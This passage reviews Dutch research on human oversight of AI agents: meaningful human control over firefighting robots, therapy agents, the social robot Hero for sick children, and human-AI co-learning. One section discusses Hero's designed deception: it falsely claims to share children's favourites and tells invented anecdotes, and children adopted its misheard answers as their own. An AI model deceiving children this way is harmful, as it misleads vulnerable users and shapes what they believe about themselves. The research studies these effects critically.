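| Understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 2 |
| Traceability | 0 | 2 |

The overloaded operator has the worse result but only one problem to solve. The inexperienced operator has three.

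To improve the method, Verhagen held an online discussion with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science who had published on meaningful human control. Most thought the cascade approach valuable though imperfect, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. They rejected a pass mark because control is a matter of degree, and they wanted to see every score, not only the last. They also warned against judging control by results, because a person who is fully in control can still make a bad decision, and a good outcome does not show that anyone was in control.

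Verhagen then added objective measures to an evaluation that had relied on judgement. As in the earlier rescue experiment, the evaluator asks questions during pauses to test involvement and understanding. To measure interaction, the evaluator can count how often the person takes over when the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision. The experts considered failing to take over much more serious than intervening unnecessarily. Afterwards, the evaluator interviews the person to find out why they missed something, because an overloaded operator may need fewer messages and an inexperienced one may need more training.

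The method comes from a single discussion of about 90 minutes, which one researcher coded. It was designed for firefighting and would need adapting for other work.

### Letting the robot decide who decides

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman used a version of this method in an experiment with 72 people. Verhagen adapted the experiment's pattern for dynamic task allocation and its questionnaire on felt control from the 2021 medical study.

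The participants supervised a simulated firefighting robot as it searched a burning office building. To estimate moral sensitivity, Verhagen asked firefighters from Rotterdam which factors mattered, and then had 54 people rate situations that combined those factors in different ways. From the ratings came a formula for each of four kinds of decision. For sending a firefighter in to rescue a victim, it was:

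M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is moral sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 otherwise.

The people who rated the situations also said how comfortable they would be with an agent making the decision. On average, they became uncomfortable above a sensitivity of 4.2. Verhagen therefore built two agents with thresholds on either side of that point. The less autonomous agent left every decision above 3.5 to the person, and the more autonomous one left only those above 5.0. With 40 minutes left, a dangerous temperature and a victim far from the source, M is 4.47, so the first agent would ask the person and the second would decide itself. At a safe temperature, M drops to 2.56 and both agents would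 decide.

Everyone worked with both agents and could take decisions back or hand them over. One group received only basic information about each allocation, including the sensitivity score. Another also saw how much each factor had raised or lowered the score. The third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written in advance.

| Result | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent |
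|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 71% | 19% |
| Trust in the agent's morality (0–7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in the agent's ability (0–7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Meaningful human control score | 51% | 47% |

The differences in moral trust and in control were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in the agent's ability was not. People also overruled the less autonomous agent's allocations less often. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to greater agent autonomy.

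The stated preferences support this less strongly than they first appear to. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the agents, even though one passed almost four times as many decisions to the human as the other. Of those who noticed, 58% preferred the less autonomous agent, 29% preferred the more autonomous one and the rest had no preference. So about 22 of the 72 participants noticed the difference and preferred to be more involved. The lower rate of overruling is better evidence because it covers all participants.

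Explaining consequences led people to take back more decisions from the agent than either of the other explanations did. With the more autonomous agent, the gap widened once sensitivity passed 4.1, roughly the level at which people had said they became uncomfortable. However, the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V = 0.086, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Verhagen also interviewed 22 participants about their reasons. Five who had seen consequences and four who had seen the factors said they took decisions back for reasons of human control and responsibility. Nobody with only the basic information gave this reason. Verhagen infers that people take on more moral responsibility when an agent explains possible consequences. The takeovers support this, but the interviews show little difference between participants who saw consequences and those who saw factors.

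### Feeling responsible and being in control

The medical study gives a reason to doubt that people who take more responsibility are also more in control. With decision support, the experts felt both responsible and in control, yet many changed their minds when the agent's advice differed from their own decisions. They assumed that the advice reflected what doctors generally do, but the researchers had based it on the choices of ten people without medical expertise.

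A Radboud University student thesis, *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, found a similar weakness in an experiment on pandemic triage. Participants advised by a biased agent that gave no explanations did not correct for its bias, even though they made the final decisions.

Van der Waa and colleagues treated a person's feeling of control as only one of three components of meaningful human control. The other two are whether the team follows ethical guidelines and whether it acts in line with the person's moral values. Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) also used three parts in a later triage experiment: subjective, normative and moral control.

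Verhagen's scoring method also guards against the mistake, because a strong sense of responsibility cannot make up for poor understanding. Explaining consequences did not significantly raise the control score, even though people took over more decisions. Verhagen argues that this is because the extra decisions were demanding. Among people who received these explanations, felt control was more often the lowest score than in the other groups, and interaction with the agent was less often the lowest. The questionnaire measured felt control partly through time pressure and keeping an overview. On this view, the explanations succeeded in prompting people to act, but people need practice to cope with the additional work.

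That may be right, but the experiment did not test training. Prompting had a limited effect. With the more autonomous agent, participants took back on average only 27% of the decisions that fell between the 4.2 threshold and the agent's own limit of 5.0, when by Verhagen's standard they should have taken back all of them.

Another problem with the comparison between the two agents is how Verhagen scored interaction. A participant who never intervened would get a perfect interaction score with the less autonomous agent, but would lose points with the more autonomous one for every decision missed between 4.2 and 5.0. The scoring has a rationale, since an agent that hands people every decision above 3.5 leaves none of these to catch. But some of the small difference in control may reflect how little people had to notice with the less autonomous agent. Verhagen argues that moving the 4.2 threshold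 would probably not change the results much. Supervising the more autonomous agent would still be the harder test, however.

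## Robots for children, virtual coaches and learning together

Most participants in the rescue and triage experiments worked with an agent only once. Other researchers around Neerincx designed agents to support the same person for weeks or months, such as a coach for trauma patients or a robot companion for children with cancer. Such an agent has to adapt to its user, because encouragement that helps one person may not help another, or may stop helping the same person a month later. It also has to remain worth using after the novelty wears off.

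### Training games and a therapy agent

Police officers, soldiers and medical staff can practise dangerous decisions in role-play, but role-plays take a lot of organising and are hard to adjust once they have started. Peeters designed a computer game that generates such exercises. The game tracks the learner's progress, chooses a learning goal and a difficulty level, and builds a scenario to match, with software agents playing the other characters. It can also change the scenario during play. Afterwards it asks learners to explain their decisions and gives hints if they can't. The instructor decides how much to leave to the software, and can set the goal, write the scenario or define how a character behaves.

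In pilot studies, adjustments during play made the scenarios more useful for learning. The generated scenarios were at least as good as those written by laypeople, but not as good as experts' scenarios. This is a strong reason to keep the instructor. Scenarios also improved when the software suggested content to fit the instructor's chosen goal.

Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) tend to avoid thinking about their trauma, yet therapy requires them to recall it. To help them do so, Tielman's agent in *A Virtual Agent for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* asks questions drawn from an ontology, a structured map of concepts and the relations between them. It combines multiple-choice and open questions and adapts them to the person's experiences. For example, if a patient indicates that the event happened indoors, such a system could then ask about the room. In an experiment,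 people described their memories in more detail with this system than with a fixed list of questions.

People followed the therapy instructions better after reading background information than after hearing the agent speak it, when the analysis controlled for how much they remembered and how connected they felt to the agent.

In *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Motivational Messages by a Virtual Agent*, Tielman, Neerincx and Brinkman (2019) studied how a virtual agent can encourage patients. They used the knowledge of 13 experts to work out which kind of message suits which situation. For instance, compliments suit patients who feel they are doing well, and empathy suits those who don't. They then asked 207 people online to imagine being in therapy and to read a message with tailored encouragement, general encouragement or none.

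Encouragement increased motivation and trust in a good outcome, and made people feel heard by the agent. Overall, tailored messages did better than general ones only at making people feel heard. When the imagined symptoms were getting worse, tailored messages also increased motivation and trust more. This suggests that tailoring matters most when a patient is most likely to give up. However, participants read a single message about an imagined illness, so it is unclear whether real patients would stay in therapy longer.

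### A robot for children with diabetes

Children with type 1 diabetes have to learn to manage their condition, often while anxious parents watch over them. Looije's doctoral thesis, *The situated Design Rationale of a social robot for child's disease self-management* (2019), describes how a robot could help. The child, a parent and a clinician agree on goals, such as learning which foods are high in carbohydrates. The robot, or its avatar on a tablet at home, then suggests activities that serve those goals, such as a quiz. Neerincx and Hindriks were the promotors.

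Looije's main contribution was to extend the group's engineering method to record why a robot has each function, from the objective it serves to how its effect is measured. For example, a designer who wants the child to feel a bond with the robot might let the robot express emotions. The expected effect might be that children pay more attention, which an observer can check on video.

The objectives came from self-determination theory, which links lasting changes in behaviour to feeling competent, free to choose and connected to the teacher. Looije tested functions that served these objectives. The results supported the expected benefits of an arithmetic game and emotional expressions that adapted to the child, and of a robot that talked about itself to encourage children to open up.

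In two further evaluations, the robot did several activities with each child. This time the children differed too much for Looije to draw conclusions, a problem the thesis describes as difficult to overcome with this group. The result is awkward because a robot in daily use would have to combine activities, and the differences between children are the reason for adapting to them.

### Getting acquainted

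Ligthart worked on a companion to distract children from stressful moments in cancer treatment, such as the insertion of a drip. The robot, a small humanoid called Hero, first had to get to know the child. This was difficult because speech recognition at the time coped poorly with children's voices. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022), in *Getting acquainted*, described five patterns for keeping the conversation going:

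- The robot pairs a closed question, such as whether the child likes chocolate, with an open one about the best kind. It processes only the first answer and simply lets the child finish the second.
- It asks questions that sound open but have predictable answers, such as what the child's favourite dessert is.
- It encourages the child with sounds and phrases, from "uh-huh" to "tell me more".
- If it fails twice to recognise an answer, the child can respond by pressing a button on its foot.
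- It follows a fixed order of six steps: the robot asks, the child answers, the robot reacts and asks why, the child explains, and the robot reacts again.

In a first study, 30 children talked about their favourite things with a robot controlled by a hidden operator. With half of the children, the robot claimed to share every favourite, while with the rest it named a different one a fifth of the time. Children made a median of 13 statements about themselves to the agreeable robot and 10 to the more independent one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Children also felt more similar to the agreeable robot, but enjoyment did not differ measurably between the groups.

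In the second study, the robot talked to 75 children without an operator. The children answered 98% of its closed questions and 88% of its open ones. "Tell me more" prompted a response 85% of the time. "Uh-huh" did so only 21% of the time, apparently because children mistook it for the start of the next question. Speech recognition failed in 27% of attempts, but repeating the question or switching to the buttons recovered nearly all the valid answers.

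Ligthart and colleagues also compared a lively version of the robot with a calmer one that spoke more slowly and made smaller gestures. They had designed the lively version for extraverted children and the calm one for introverts. Both groups told the calm robot more, with an overall average of 27 statements compared with 22 for the lively one.

How personal the children's statements were seemed to matter more than how many they made. As a reason for liking France, "my aunt lives there" counted as more personal than "Disneyland is there". Children who gave more personal reasons tended to like the robot more (r = 0.34) and to gain more in positive mood (r = 0.26), while the number of statements was not significantly related to either. These correlations are modest, and children who already liked the robot may have confided in it more. Mood improved in 48 of the 72 children in that analysis,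 but there was no comparison group, and the session also included a dance and a tickling game.

### Remembering the child

Children may enjoy a first conversation with a robot but lose interest in later ones. In *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) gave 46 children, nearly all aged 8 to 10, five conversations of about 15 minutes each with the robot Hero over two months. Three professional writers helped create the dialogue, which worked like a television serial. Hero was training for the Robot Olympics, asked the child for help before each event, and finally revealed that it had won silver.

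From the second session, the robot used its memory with 24 of the children. It addressed them by name, mentioned things they had told it, chose some topics to match their interests and kept to their earlier decisions about the story. It also greeted them with a secret handshake they had invented together. The other 22 children had conversations of the same length, but the robot greeted them with a wave and made general remarks. For example, it might say that it had learned about dogs instead of telling a child that it knew they liked sheep.

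Two children in the no-memory group dropped out to concentrate on schoolwork, leaving 44 in the analysis. The closeness scores below are means and the rest are medians, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| After the fifth session | With memory | Without memory | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to continue | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Closeness to the robot | 3.95 | 3.41 | Yes |
| Continuity between sessions | 4.75 | 3.50 | Yes |
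| Familiarity of the conversation | 4.67 | 4.33 | No |
| Similarity to the robot | 3.75 | 3.38 | No |

Over the weeks of the study, children's closeness to the robot held steady until the third session and then fell by more than half a point in both groups, though less steeply when the robot remembered them. In *Shaping the Child-Robot Relationship*, Ligthart writes that children keep feeling close to a robot that remembers them, but it is more accurate to say that their closeness declined more slowly. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children first rated the friendship they hoped for and later the one they had. That is possible, but the questionnaire cannot distinguish such a shift in what children rated from a real loss of closeness.

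Willingness to continue fell significantly in the group without memory and did not change significantly in the group with it. The evidence is weaker than the final scores suggest, because the difference in how the two groups changed over the five sessions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). The gap also appeared only in the last session, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

Besides memory, the serial story kept children in both groups interested. Ligthart's thesis reports that children looked forward to the sessions partly to find out what happened next. The handshake made 44% of children smile, against 14% for the wave, but this may be partly because a dance move set to a popular song is more fun than a wave, even if nobody remembers it.

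*Back to School* (Ligthart, de Droog and colleagues, 2024) tested a much longer gap. A robot helped 113 children practise maths in three sessions and returned nine months later for a fourth, when it recalled a few things each child had told it. The relationship was sustained better with personalisation than without it, provided that children noticed the references to what they had said. Hindriks co-authored this study but Neerincx did not, so Ligthart has continued the work beyond the collaboration with Neerincx.

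### Sleep lessons at a cancer clinic

Ligthart and his co-authors tested their designs on healthy schoolchildren to avoid burdening sick children. Van Bindsbergen, van der Hoek and colleagues took the robot to the outpatient clinic of the Princess Máxima Center, a Dutch children's cancer hospital, for *Interactive Education on Sleep Hygiene with a Social Robot* (2022). Sleep problems are common during cancer treatment, and the researchers wanted to teach families better sleep habits.

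Hero introduced itself to 28 children as a sleep professor. In about ten minutes, it asked 14 questions on topics such as screens before bedtime, worries and evening snacks, and gave advice based on the answers. A tablet showed pictures and offered multiple-choice answers when speech recognition failed. Parents attended, and each family took home a magnet with the tips.

Every child completed the session, and on average they rated it 8.6 out of 10, but the robot could not yet run it alone. Just over half the children had to use the tablet after speech recognition failed, and a researcher often stepped in. The children learned quickly, and the share who needed help fell from 59% on the first two questions to 3% on the last two.

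Two weeks later, parents' ratings of their children's sleep habits had risen by an average of 0.10 on a six-point scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence that the robot helped. The study had no comparison group, the parents had heard the advice themselves, and the magnet may have contributed to the change. The questionnaire also measured habits, not how well the children slept. Van Bindsbergen and colleagues call for a larger study. A single session also cannot show whether children would still listen after several visits.

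The study is only modest evidence of Neerincx's own influence. Hospital researchers conceived and ran it, Ligthart and Hindriks supplied the software, and the article credits Neerincx with reviewing and editing the text.

### Children's attachment to robots

If a robot makes children want to come back, they may become too attached to it. Caroline van Straten of the University of Amsterdam, who led the development of the closeness questionnaire used in the memory study, has studied children's relationships with robots. Van Straten (2020) explains that some critics consider these relationships deceptive or inauthentic and fear that they could damage friendships with other children. Others compare the deception to stage magic, or argue that a bond with a robot can be good for a child.

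Parts of Hero's design could be called deceptive. It claims to share children's favourites, tells made-up anecdotes about its life and encourages long answers that it does not process. Ligthart and colleagues reply that children generally know the anecdotes are fiction and play along. Hero also explains at the start that it is still learning, which prepares children for its mistakes.

A robot may influence children even when they know its story is invented. In the second study of first meetings, the robot misheard 8.7% of answers, and children most often responded by adopting the wrong answer as their own. Some may only have been polite, but Ligthart and colleagues take this as confirmation that children are open to suggestion from a robot. They want the robot to be able to correct such errors, because it might otherwise base later conversations on something the child never said.

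The same researchers conclude that designers should make children comfortable enough to share more personal things, but acknowledge that nobody has yet established how much intimacy is appropriate. In the memory study, they kept to harmless topics such as food and animals, switched on the microphone only for answers and withheld children's names from Google's speech service. These precautions protect privacy but do not address friendships, which neither paper measured. Five short conversations are unlikely to displace a friend, but a companion that stays with a child through months of treatment might have a greater effect.

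Designers may be able to reduce the deception without losing the relationship. In the doctoral thesis *The next best friend*, van Straten found that being open with children about what a robot is can change how they see and relate to it, but does not prevent them from forming a relationship with it.

### Co-learning in a rescue team

Hero collects facts about a child but does not learn how to work with one. In co-learning, a person and an agent both learn over time about the task, each other and their teamwork. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2022) tested whether planned learning activities could help.

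The 35 participants carried out a simulated search-and-rescue mission with a robot. Only the person could treat victims, and only the robot could clear rubble from a building's entrance. A TNO colleague secretly played the robot, following a model of what the robot was supposed to know. Everyone did the task twice, and in the first round the colleague deliberately made the robot perform below its best. One group went straight to the second round, while the other first completed two learning activities.

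In the first activity, the participant reviewed a report of the robot's actions and of what it had known and intended at each point. In the second, the participant wrote a new rule for the robot, which then explained how the rule would change its behaviour. A participant who found that the robot lacked some knowledge could therefore supply it before the next round.

TNO's *Human-AI Co-Learning*, a summary for the Dutch Ministry of Defence, reports that these participants learned what was wrong with the robot's knowledge and how to correct it. They also paid more attention to the robot in the second round and described its behaviour more accurately. But Schoonderwoerd and colleagues found no effect on how fluently the team worked together or how well it performed.

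A single further round may have given people too little time to use what they had learned. The sample was also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. But van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, obtained a similar result after revising the task. Participants liked the robot more, interacted with it more and showed greater commitment than in the earlier study. The learning activities again improved knowledge and understanding, but not team performance. Better understanding of the system did not lead to measurably better results in the insulin study either.

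### How collaboration patterns emerge

Those experiments tested learning activities that researchers had planned, whereas Van Zoelen studied what people and machines work out for themselves. TNO funded the thesis, and van den Bosch was its external adviser. The thesis covers three situations: a physical robot controlled by a hidden operator, a virtual agent that learned by itself, and a physical robot that learned by itself. The last two used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward.

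People and machines adjusted to each other in sudden shifts rather than gradually. They settled into a strategy, which van Zoelen calls a collaboration pattern, and kept to it until something in the task changed. A rescue team might have the robot clear all the rubble until a wall threatens to collapse, then let the person choose each stone. With the learning machines, the strategy appeared both in what the person did and in what the software had learned.

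One proposition defended with the thesis is that an AI system does not need a formal model of its human partner to adapt properly. This challenges the approach of Verhagen and Centeio Jorge, who both want agents to build a model of the person. Van Zoelen's experiments show that a machine can adapt without such a model, but they do not show that it adapts as well as it would with one. Some teams could not sustain a successful pattern and performed poorly.

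Van Zoelen thought this might be because the partners had no way to discuss their strategies, and therefore built an ontology for describing collaboration patterns and an interface for recording them. When people notice a strategy that works, they can write down what each partner does and in what situation. The machine can then carry out its part whenever that situation comes up again.

In the final experiment, teams with these tools improved more over time than teams without them, but the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. People rated the collaboration much more highly when they had the tools. They also used the tools to give the machine orders, which ended the kind of mutual adaptation seen in the other teams.

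Van Zoelen argues that people like to control machines as tools, and that a machine can be a true partner only if people accept that it is better than they are at some things. The Rotterdam firefighters, who preferred active control to full autonomy, might not want such a partner. When people take charge, something is lost only if the machine has learned something worth following, and in the earlier experiments it had not always done so.
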